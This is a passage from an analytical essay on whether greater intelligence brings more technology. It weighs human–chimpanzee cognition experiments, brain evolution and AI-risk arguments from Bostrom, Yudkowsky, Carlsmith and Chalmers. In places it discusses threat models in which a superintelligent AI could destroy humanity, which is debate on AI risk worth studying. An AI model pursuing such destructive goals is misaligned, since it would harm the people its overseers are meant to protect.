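# Does more intelligence bring more technology? The argument from humans and other species

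## The argument and the terms it uses

Many people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take the fact that humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have not, as evidence about what thinking can do. They reason that something in human minds made rockets possible, and that a machine with much more of it would invent things that humans could not. Their work relies heavily on this inference to connect the idea that a machine might think far better than people with the idea that such a machine would be powerful in the physical world, since the first could easily be true without the second.

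Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Humans make technology of a kind that no other species makes.
2. A property of human thinking explains this.
3. The property comes in degrees, and humans are not near its limit.
4. Technological output rises more than in proportion to the property.

If all four premises hold, a mind with much more of the property would invent far more than humans do. Writers tend to combine the premises in a sentence or two, although they are very different kinds of claim. Premise 1 is an observation that almost nobody disputes. Premise 2 is about what caused something in the past, premise 3 is mostly about minds that do not exist yet, and premise 4 is about the shape of a curve.

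### What the terms mean

The usual name for the property in premise 2 is *general intelligence*, the ability to understand and solve problems in many domains, including domains for which neither evolution nor training prepared the mind. Rob Bensinger focuses on domains that evolution did not prepare us for in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which he wrote in 2023 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that works on AI risk. He defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), even though skill at either never helped our ancestors have more children.

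In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), also of MIRI, writes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer looks at both and designs a dam with a honeycomb structure. He qualifies the word "general" because human minds plainly do not take in everything, and many people have tried to learn linear algebra and failed. He instead credits humans with "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees.

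Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement to its first chapter, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they point out that a peregrine falcon would drown in the sea and a sperm whale would not survive an attempt to fly, while humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale inside metal shells they designed. They treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, could play only chess. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, could also learn chess and Atari video games, but could not go to the shop for milk. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of any of this. Their rule of thumb is to consider how much a mind can learn rather than how much it already knows.

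General intelligence in this sense is different from IQ, which measures how people differ from one another. The LessWrong reference article *General intelligence* explains the difference with an analogy from flight. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane should study how birds stay up at all, and would learn little from why one pigeon turns faster than another. A more sceptical essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, argues that individual humans are not very general, and that humans in organisations, or humans with computers, come closer to general intelligence than any single person does.

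*Technology-building ability* is the capacity to invent, improve and make working tools and processes. Using or copying a tool does not count. Most drivers could not have invented the car, and a factory can make a drug that nobody on its staff could have discovered.

Keeping this ability separate from intelligence prevents premise 2 from being true by definition. If "intelligence" simply means whatever produces technology, the Moon landing is no evidence that intelligence explains technology. Yudkowsky comes close to this definition when he half-jokingly defines intelligence by listing things brains do, such as playing chess, pricing bonds, working out gravity and inventing guns. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that this combines understanding and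 acting in one concept and so builds the conclusion into the premise. The objection has some force, because a mind could understand the world superbly and still have no means to act in it. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) identifies this possibility as an important topic of debate. Inventors need experiments, materials and some way to handle them. Any such input is a *bottleneck* if it limits how fast technology advances, however good the thinking is.

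*Social learning* means acquiring a skill or belief from others instead of working it out alone, as when a child learns to tie a knot by watching a parent. *Cumulative culture* is the knowledge and tools that people pass on through social learning and improve over generations, until no individual could have invented them alone. A Moon rocket is an extreme example, because its engineers relied on centuries of metallurgy, chemistry and calculus that they learned from books. Some researchers treat a whole population of connected people as a *collective brain*, a single system that finds, spreads and recombines ideas.

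*Superintelligence*, finally, is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

### Who makes the argument

The conclusion predates the comparison with chimpanzees. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Chalmers (2010) quotes a widely quoted passage from it in *The Singularity*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and it would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

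Good's argument doesn't rely on comparing humans with other animals, because his definition already includes superiority at invention. If a machine beats every human at every intellectual activity, and inventing is one of those activities, then the machine is better than humans at inventing. This makes the argument hard to dispute but not very informative. It leaves open whether anyone could build such a machine, whether inventing is purely an intellectual activity, and how much a mind would gain from being somewhat better than humans at thinking. Later writers brought in other animals partly to fill these gaps with a real example.

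Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes this argument in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that relatively small changes in the size and organisation of the ancestral brain led to a great leap in cognitive ability, which let humans think abstractly, share complicated thoughts and accumulate information over generations. Yudkowsky and Soares present the same idea in the first chapter of their book, "Humanity's Special Power". In the supplement, they stress that human ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so the skill to build skyscrapers and Moon rockets cannot be in human genes as ready-made knowledge. It has to come from an ability to learn about things humans were not born understanding.

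When Bensinger calls general intelligence powerful, he largely means that science is powerful. He thinks the payoff should be so large partly because having all the sciences at once is worth a lot more than the sum of what each would bring on its own. For example, a mind that can do both chemistry and electronics can make batteries.

Joe Carlsmith gives the most cautious version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He starts from the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon copper mine, and asks what makes such things possible. Something about human minds seems to him centrally important. He describes it as a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and adds that people exercise these abilities within a culture and a technology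 that they inherit. His candidate for the property in premise 2 is therefore these abilities together with the inherited culture and technology.

Carlsmith also reports the common argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should therefore be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. He calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". One of his reasons is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Another is that a single human, without help or education, would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. In a footnote he grants that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, and that the roles of intelligence, culture and economic exchange in human dominance are a real difficulty for the whole picture.

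### Where each premise can fail

Premise 1 needs the words "of a kind" because other animals also use tools, and some make them. The claim has to be about technology such as rockets and antibiotics, or at least about technology that keeps improving.

The trouble with premise 2 is that humans differ from chimpanzees in many ways at once. Yudkowsky names two that have nothing directly to do with how well one brain thinks: there are many more humans, and they communicate far better. He compares the problem to an investment portfolio that returned 20% last year. The more of that return came from stocks, the less can have come from bonds. Similarly, any part of the gap that is due to population size or writing is not due to better brains. But he also points out that these causes depend on each other. Chimpanzees who could share their thoughts perfectly would probably still not arrive at linear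 algebra in a million years. Both points seem right, and together they make it very hard to tell how much each cause contributed.

Premise 3 contains two claims. The first is that the property comes in degrees, on a scale that includes apes, people and machines. Chalmers says that his own argument assumes a measure assigning an intelligence value to arbitrary systems, and that someone might deny that any such single property exists. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this assumption the linear model of intelligence, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. If different abilities don't increase together, a machine could be far above humans in some respects and below them in others, and "much more of the property" would have no clear meaning. Carlsmith answers that many useful comparisons have several dimensions. For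 example, a mansion is a better house than a shack, even though houses can be good in more than one way.

Premise 3 also claims that there is *headroom*, a large distance between human thinking and the best thinking that is physically possible. Carlsmith argues for this from hardware, using figures from the third chapter of Bostrom's book. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at most a few hundred metres a second, while light in a cable is about a million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures show that physics allows faster and bigger thinking machines, but they do not by themselves show that such machines would have better ideas. Bensinger relies more on the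 flaws of human thinking, such as its biases and its tiny working memory.

Premise 4 is the one that a formula helps with. Write *g* for the amount of the property and *T* for technological output, and suppose that *T* grows as some power of *g*:

*T* = *c* · *g*^*a*

Here *c* is a constant and *a* is the steepness. Doubling *g* doubles the output if *a* = 1, multiplies it by eight if *a* = 3, and adds only about 41% if *a* = ½. Premise 4 is that *a* is greater than 1. The conclusion could still hold without this premise if machines came to have thousands of times more of the property than humans have, but if the relation is steep, a fairly modest lead is enough.

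There is no agreed unit for *g*, so the steepness of the curve depends partly on how *g* is defined. If *a* = 3, for example, we can define a new quantity equal to *g* cubed, and output will rise in proportion to it. To make premise 4 a substantive claim, we have to measure the mind by something physical, such as brain tissue, energy or computing power. Yudkowsky tries brain size, noting that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so getting from an ape to an engineer did not take a hundredfold increase in hardware. But he warns that we can learn very little from this ratio, since most of the difference probably lies in how the brain works rather than how big it is.

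Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than the mice in Carlsmith's example, but they have almost no more technology. Humans are more intelligent still, and have built spacecraft. This pattern fits a curve that keeps getting steeper. It also fits a single threshold beyond which more intelligence brings no more technology, or a curve that rises sharply and then flattens just above human intelligence. Three species are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

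The history of research provides evidence against steepness. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, compares looking for ideas to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies used far more money and labour. These figures count against the idea that more thinking always brings proportionally more technology, but they measure the return on adding researchers of the usual human ability. A much better mind might find ideas that all those people missed, or it might find that few are left,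 and we can't tell which from drug approvals.

### Better inventions, better minds and the question of goals

Discussions of AI often mix the argument about technology with a claim about self-improvement. Good's passage contains both. In it, an ultraintelligent machine designs other machines, including better thinking machines that design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

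Chalmers states this second argument carefully. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will first be AI, then AI+, and then, through machines designing their successors, AI++. The last step relies on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*. In his 2012 wording, which Yudkowsky quotes, the thesis is that within a certain class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that those in the class can design.

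The proportionality thesis relates gains in intelligence to further gains in intelligence, while premise 4 relates intelligence to technology such as vaccines, engines and rockets. Either can be true without the other. Chalmers considers how his thesis might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that intelligence would level off about a fifth above where it began. If technology depends steeply enough on intelligence, that gain might still bring many inventions. The thesis might also hold, with each machine designing a more intelligent one, while every new drug still had to wait years for its clinical trial.

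Even if Chalmers's argument succeeded completely, it would establish only that AI++ will exist. We would still need premise 4 to know what AI++ could build.

Yudkowsky's model of self-improvement also shows the difference. He borrows the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, which was enough for the reaction to grow without levelling off. An intelligence explosion requires the mental counterpart of *k* to exceed one, so that each improvement in thinking leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Premise 4 does not require this, because engineers could build a machine once, never improve it, and still find that it invents better than they do.

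Premise 4 also involves no timescale, whereas the intelligence explosion does. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, defines the explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, and Thorstad's main objection is to the speed. He calculates that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Someone could fully accept his objection and still believe that a superintelligence, whenever it came, would invent a great deal.

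What AI systems would want is a separate question. Yudkowsky treats it separately under the name of the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that highly capable minds can have almost any set of preferences. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds the same division in the 2025 book. One of the book's premises is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, and another is that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. The comparison with chimpanzees bears only on the first premise, because a machine a thousand times as inventive as humanity might use that ability to fight malaria.

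### What the comparison has to establish

The Moon landing supports the conclusion only if intelligence caused the gap in technology, small increases in intelligence bring large increases in technology, and this remains true above the human level. No single case tests all three conditions.

The cause of the gap is the easiest part to investigate, because several rough comparisons are available. Comparing humans with chimpanzees, their nearest living relatives, shows which mental abilities chimpanzees lack, and so what the property in premise 2 could be. Neanderthals are a harder test, since their brains were about as large as ours and, as Yudkowsky notes, may have been larger, yet they left no cities. Dolphins, whales and elephants also have large brains but almost no technology. If some of them turn out to be highly intelligent, then intelligence is not enough on its own, and technology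 also depends on something else, such as hands, dry land or fire. Human societies come closest to a controlled comparison, because their members have equal brains. Some have built steamships, while others lost the ability to make tools their grandparents had. Differences in intelligence cannot account for that, so the case for cultural explanations is strongest there.

The evolution of the human brain is one source of evidence about how steep the curve is. The relevant facts are how much the brain had to change, and what evolution was selecting for, before the technology appeared. Gifted people are another source. If people of much higher measured ability invent far more than colleagues with the same schooling and libraries, the curve is steep at least within the human range.

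Comparisons with apes, Neanderthals and prodigies cannot show whether the pattern continues above the level of the best humans, because none of them thinks better than that. The human advantage might also have come from crossing a *one-time threshold*, such as gaining language, which brings a large benefit that cannot be repeated. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are the only minds that already outdo people at some demanding mental work, so what they have and have not managed to invent is the nearest thing to a direct observation of what happens above the human level.

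## Humans and chimpanzees: what differs between the two minds

To find out how much the minds of individual humans and chimpanzees differ, we have to exclude what humans gain from schooling, writing and inherited tools. Psychologists have mostly done this by testing children too young to have had much of them. Their results point to a real difference between individual minds, but it is far larger in some skills than in others, and nobody has managed to express it as a single number.

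### Brain size and neurons

The human brain weighs about three and a half times as much as a chimpanzee's. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, gives its weight as 1.35 kilograms, while chimpanzee brains mostly weigh a little under 400 grams. Yudkowsky rounds this up generously to around four times, which would make a chimpanzee's brain about 340 grams. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) uses a ratio of roughly three for the great apes, which would make it 450 grams.

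The gap in neurons is smaller. Azevedo and colleagues (2009), who describe the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, counted about 86 billion neurons in it, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Cell and Neuron Density Estimates in One Chimpanzee Hemisphere*, estimated 3.7 billion neurons in half of a chimpanzee's cortex. Doubling that gives 7.4 billion, so humans have a little more than twice as many cortical neurons, though the chimpanzee estimate comes from one animal and may not be typical of the species.

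Neither ratio seems large enough to explain a Moon landing, and people draw opposite conclusions from that. De Waal stresses that no area of the human brain is disproportionately large and takes this similarity as a reason to expect similar minds, whereas Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to how the brain works. The anatomy is compatible with both views, because the size and structure of a brain don't show how it works, just as the weight and chips of a computer don't show which programs it runs.

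### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues wanted to know whether humans are better than apes at thinking in general or specifically at learning from each other. Under what they call the *general intelligence hypothesis*, a bigger brain improves memory, learning speed and inference for every kind of problem, so children should beat apes by a similar margin on all tasks. Under their own *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, humans have special early skills for communicating with people and learning from them, and use those skills to acquire most other human abilities. In that case, at some age children should be no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already much better at tasks involving people.

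They tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were still several years from school. Each subject spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and pulling in a reward with a stick. In the social tasks, subjects had to copy a demonstrated solution, find a reward from an experimenter's cues, or work out what someone had been trying to do when the attempt failed. These are the average shares of correct responses:

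| Skill | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |

The scores for individual tasks cast considerable doubt on the conclusion many writers draw from this result, that humans have no general advantage over chimpanzees, only a social one. Children and chimpanzees tied on causality largely because of the stick task. Each subject had one attempt at using the stick, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, which required a judgment before acting. When the clue was a noise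 made by the hidden reward, for example, they were right 85% of the time and the chimpanzees 61%. Without the stick task, the children average 80% on causality and the chimpanzees 63%.

Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern and conceded that the distinctively human ability might be understanding invisible causes, including other people's intentions. That ability would be much closer to general intelligence, and engineers use it constantly.

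Guessing also made the physical scores look more alike. A subject could score by luck on 90% of the physical tasks, for instance by picking one of two or three cups, but on only 33% of the social tasks. If a subject who understands nothing still gets a third or half of the answers right, a difference in understanding produces a smaller difference in the score.

The social gap also depends heavily on social learning, which took only three trials but makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. It is also unclear how much of this lead has to do with technology. Herrmann and colleagues mention that pet dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, presumably because people have bred dogs to live with them. Dogs have invented nothing, so being good at reading a human experimenter cannot be enough for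 invention.

Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old and averaged 10, so a tie means that a toddler did about as well as an ape at or near maturity. Wobber (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared subjects of the same age, using 48 children and more than 40 chimpanzees and bonobos, all between about two and four. Most of the apes were orphans in sanctuaries in the two Congos. At two, children and apes did equally well on physical tasks, but the children were already ahead on social ones. By four, the children were ahead on both, and the apes' skill at physical tasks had not changed. Wobber also followed 44 young apes for three years and found support for the same pattern.

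The famous tie therefore comes from an age when human development has barely started. Wobber's results don't explain why the children pulled ahead. One reason may be that their brains were still maturing in ways that ape brains were not. But by age four the children had also had two more years of conversation with adults, and the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that social skills will speed up the rest of cognitive development.

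### A puzzle box with three stages

None of these tests required subjects to build on something they had already worked out. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, *Science*, 2012) describes a box designed to require this. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button then let the door slide further to release a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to release the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got bigger and more attractive stickers at each stage.

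Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had the box for 30 hours. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four others reached the second. Live Science's *Why Chimps Didn't Invent Computers* quotes Kevin Laland, one of the researchers, saying that the successful female's solution did not seem to spread. Dean and colleagues also trained one female in each of four other groups to open all three stages, but letting her group watch her helped very little. A group of capuchin monkeys had the box for 53 hours, and none got past the second stage. The 35 children, aged three and four, worked in groups of up to five, and 15 reached the third stage within their two and a half hours with the box.

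The children treated the box as a shared task. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases in which one child gave another an instruction, such as to push a particular button, and 215 in which a child gave away a sticker. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. All 15 children who finished had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied what they saw others do. Of the eight children who did not solve even the first stage, seven had neither copied others in this way nor received help.

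Dean and colleagues also checked whether chimpanzee society was holding the animals back. They found no sign that dominant animals kept others away from the box, that theft discouraged the solvers, or that the animals ignored low-ranking inventors. The chimpanzees also clearly wanted the grapes and did not settle for carrot. Many tried to reach the food by poking stalks through small holes that let out its smell, much as wild chimpanzees fish for termites, and all 29 of these attempts were for the best food available at the time.

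Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity directly caused the children's success. AFP's *Is sharing the key to advanced society?* (2012) quotes a commentary, co-written by the anthropologist Clark Barrett, which warned that "unmeasured third variables" might explain both the difference between the species and the differences among the children. Dean and colleagues had already argued that teaching and gifts come from another child, so the recipient's own ability cannot explain them. I don't think that settles the question, because children may be more willing to help someone who is obviously interested in the box.

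The missing experiment was to let children try the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, did this with 35 children of about the same age. Each child had one 20-minute session and nobody to copy. Some reached the final stage, so help from other children is not necessary. Reindl and colleagues conclude that the box does not show whether children can learn something too hard to invent alone.

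Their result also bears on how much individual human and chimpanzee minds differ. A small child working alone can do in 20 minutes what 32 of 33 chimpanzees, who were free to watch each other, failed to do in 30 hours. Copying cannot explain that, though familiarity might explain some of it, since children at English nurseries have met plenty of buttons and dials. Still, it looks more like a difference in individual problem-solving than anything in the 2007 averages does. People usually cite the experiment for the opposite conclusion.

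### Chimpanzee tool traditions

Wild chimpanzees have modest technology. Some communities in West Africa crack nuts with stone or wooden hammers. Some in Central Africa make a hole in a termite nest with a thick stick, then fish for the insects with a thinner one whose end they have frayed into a brush. Other communities have the same nuts available but do not crack them, so primatologists regard such habits as traditions that the young learn from their elders.

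Whether any of this is cumulative culture depends on the definition, and Reindl and colleagues describe two that researchers use. The looser definition requires only that a practice improve as it passes from one individual to another. Food washing by some Japanese macaques seems to qualify, because it became more efficient over 60 years. The stricter definition, used here, also requires that no individual could have invented the result alone. The bow and arrow probably meets that standard, but a macaque's practice of digging a pool to rinse potatoes may not.

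When Dean and colleagues wrote, decades of fieldwork had produced no unambiguous case of the stricter kind in chimpanzees, but the primatologist Victoria Horner thought it was too early to rule one out. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, she says that chimpanzees can imitate and behave generously, and that there is suggestive evidence of teaching when they crack nuts. She thinks they just take longer to invent something and need to see it more often before they learn it.

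Newer evidence partly supports her view. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate*, gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in total. In three months none of them worked out how to operate it, although they had everything they needed. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. So chimpanzees can learn skills from each other that they do not discover on their own, which many researchers had doubted. But humans designed the box and taught the first solution, so the experiment does not show whether chimpanzees can build up a difficult skill themselves.

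Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024), in *Population Connectivity Shapes the Distribution and Complexity of Chimpanzee Cumulative Culture*, compared the tools that wild chimpanzee populations use with genetic traces of past migration between them. Populations that shared the most complex techniques, in which an animal uses several tools in sequence, tended to have exchanged migrants. This is what we would expect if such techniques are hard to reinvent and spread when animals who know them move. However, the finding is a correlation, and even the most elaborate of these techniques involves only a few sticks.

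Small children are not very good at cumulative culture either. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that they did not build on each other's work in an open-ended construction task. But they may be more willing than chimpanzees to give up a method that works. Without that willingness, even an animal that copies well will not improve on its first adequate solution. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) taught American children aged three to five an inefficient way to open a puzzle box and then showed them a better one. Most of the children switched, at least at first, whereas chimpanzees in earlier experiments generally had not.

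### Are individual humans barely smarter?

Some people conclude from this that humans are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees and are only better at copying. In the magazine profile *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes 2016), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits human success to "our unique ability to learn from others, not to our raw brainpower". According to the profile, chimpanzees compare well even with adult humans in working memory, processing speed and simple strategy games. One commenter in the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* goes much further, claiming that the individual intelligence of the two species is "virtually the same".

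The best-known comparison with adult humans involves Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, whose results Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in 2007. The numerals 1 to 9 appear at random places on a touchscreen, and white squares replace them as soon as he starts tapping. He then taps the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. De Waal tried the task and could not keep track of more than five numbers after staring at them for many seconds, while Ayumu can manage five after seeing them for about a fifth of a second.

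People who practise do much better than de Waal did, so it was unfair to compare a trained chimpanzee with an untrained professor. De Waal reports that a later study trained humans up to Ayumu's level with five numbers, though he adds that nobody has matched Ayumu on nine, which Ayumu gets right 80% of the time. De Waal has spent much of his career arguing against claims of human uniqueness, and his account reflects that. Even if Ayumu does have a better memory of this kind, it is one narrow skill, which Matsuzawa himself calls the "one thing" at which chimpanzees beat humans. Nothing suggests that this skill would help anyone develop technology such as an engine.

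The commenter's evidence that humans and chimpanzees are nearly equal in intelligence is that a feral child, raised without human culture, behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. Herrmann and colleagues similarly say that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. This may well be true, but a child deprived of care and company is badly damaged, so we can learn little from such a child about what human brains can do.

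The reverse comparison, giving a chimpanzee a human upbringing, is more informative. In the 1930s and 1940s, American psychologists raised infant chimpanzees in their own homes. The animals learned a lot but never spoke more than a few words. Because apes' throats are poorly suited to speech, later researchers taught apes hand signs or symbols, but none of these apes went on to learn what an ordinary ten-year-old learns at school. Both species had roughly the same culture and the results were very different, so much of the difference must come from the individual brain.

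Henrich could still be right that chimpanzee brains lack a talent for learning from others. But that talent is hard to separate from intelligence when the skill is complicated. Dean and colleagues found that their chimpanzees learned the first stage of the puzzle box from each other, but found no sign of this at the higher stages, where a learner has to grasp that the button matters only after the door has moved. They also acknowledge that the children who copied most may have done well partly because of their general ability. Someone may be able to copy a move just by seeing it, but learning calculus from a book requires understanding what the book says.

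Yudkowsky gives the number thirty-seven as an example of a concept that humans can grasp and chimpanzees cannot represent at all. Another commenter in the thread notes that most people can learn mathematics but few would have invented Arabic numerals, which seems to weaken the example. Human adults certainly owe the concept to their culture in that sense. At two and a half, before anyone has taught them much arithmetic, children are no better with quantities than chimpanzees are. But nearly all of those children will understand thirty-seven within a few years, and no amount of teaching has enabled a chimpanzee to do arithmetic with such numbers. I think comparisons with toddlers miss most of the difference between the two species because they measure what each mind can already do, and how much it can learn is more important.

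### Population, communication and individual ability

Even a large difference between individual human and chimpanzee minds would not explain the whole gap in technology, because humans also communicate better and number about eight billion, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Yudkowsky compares these causes to an investment portfolio, in which giving more credit to one leaves less for the others. That comparison fits causes whose effects add up, but he also says that these causes depend on each other, which suggests that their effects multiply.

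Suppose, for illustration, that technological output is individual ability times communication, and that chimpanzees score 1 on both and humans score 10 on both. Chimpanzees then produce 1 and humans produce 100. If humans had only chimpanzee-level ability, their output would fall to 10, a loss of 90%. If they instead had only chimpanzee-level communication, they would also lose 90%. Each cause seems to deserve 90% of the credit, which is impossible if the shares have to add up to 100%. When causes are jointly necessary, there is no fact about what fraction is due to better brains. We can still ask what would happen if one cause increased and the other stayed the same, which is closer to the question the argument about AI depends on.

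Experiments can remove one of these causes at a time. In the puzzle-box study, the children were in groups of about four and the chimpanzees in groups of about eight, so the larger human population cannot explain why the children did better. Reindl and colleagues tested children alone, which also removed communication between them, and some still solved the box. These tasks are very small, however, and Yudkowsky accepts that no single brain discovered electricity and put it to use. Speech and writing let thinking accumulate across people and centuries, so a modest difference between individuals might grow into an enormous one.

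David Chapman objects, in a passage from *Better without AI* quoted in the forum thread, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Their power took off only in the last few thousand years, he writes, apparently without any increase in innate intelligence. A commenter replies that even early humans depended on cooking and other ways of preparing food that they had to learn from each other, so they were already on a different path from chimpanzees. The commenter seems right about that, but Chapman's point about timing still stands. If human brains have been about as good as they are now for most of that period, better brains alone cannot explain when the technology arrived, even if they were necessary for it.

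The post that opens the thread notes that leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent, a point much like Carlsmith's about mice. The post's author suspects that humans differ from other animals in some more qualitative way, which would make the human advantage a poor guide to what a further increase in intelligence would bring.

How much more technology a more intelligent mind would produce therefore depends largely on what gives individual humans their advantage over chimpanzees. If it is mainly an understanding of hidden causes, for which the causality tasks give some evidence, a mind with much more of it might find mechanisms that no human has thought of. If the advantage is mainly a talent for learning from others, a mind with far more of that talent would quickly learn everything humanity already knows, but might then make new discoveries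 as slowly as humans do.

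## From ape to human: what evolution selected for

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago. The human brain then grew three or four times as large, a modest change by the standards of evolution, and farming, steel and spacecraft appeared at the very end of that period. One reading of this history is that a little more intelligence brings much more technology. Another is that natural selection had never favoured building technology before, so apes were much worse at it than they could have been, and the sudden improvement is weak evidence about the value of intelligence.

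### Why the brain grew

Yudkowsky's case for the first reading starts with energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's supply, which could otherwise go to the immune system or muscle. If a unit of energy did more good in the immune system, individuals with slightly smaller brains and better immunity would leave more descendants, and the species would evolve in that direction until a unit of energy did about as much good in either place. The size of an organ is therefore a rough guide to how much a slightly larger one would have helped reproduction.

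Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy. If the animal is already clever enough to outwit the deer it hunts, and being cleverer would not catch more deer, selection will shrink the brain and free the saved energy for other uses. The brain will also shrink if one part of it limits the rest and takes a lot of energy to enlarge, because the saved neurons then can't add much more thinking. But if more thinking is still useful, a larger brain becomes more worthwhile than before, because each unit of energy now supports more thinking. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can raise total spending on lighting because each unit of light costs less.

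Human ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky concludes from this that larger brains kept producing more useful thinking and that more thinking kept producing more offspring, without sharply diminishing returns at either step.

This assumes that brains also came to work better. He thinks they did because strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If an *Australopithecus* (an early upright-walking relative of ours) had needed only a brain four times as large to become human, the change would probably have taken much less than five million years. He also suspects a feedback loop in which better mental algorithms and extra neurons each made the other more valuable.

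Yudkowsky also points out that getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement were much harder than the last. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and thinks selection for intelligence was probably growing stronger over the period. If so, the later improvements could have been harder, with stronger selection making up for the added difficulty.

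### How little a larger brain proves

Yudkowsky admits that brain growth gives him no curve, only the conclusion that returns were not falling sharply. A small model shows how weak that conclusion is. Let *b* be the energy that goes to the brain and *e* its efficiency, so that the amount of thinking is *e* · *b*. Suppose the benefit to survival and reproduction grows as some power *s* of the thinking:

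benefit = (*e* · *b*)^*s*

If *s* is below 1, each extra bit of thinking helps less than the one before. The brain settles at the size where one more unit of energy would do equal good anywhere else in the body. As long as energy keeps the same value elsewhere, that size is proportional to

*e*^(*s*/(1 − *s*))

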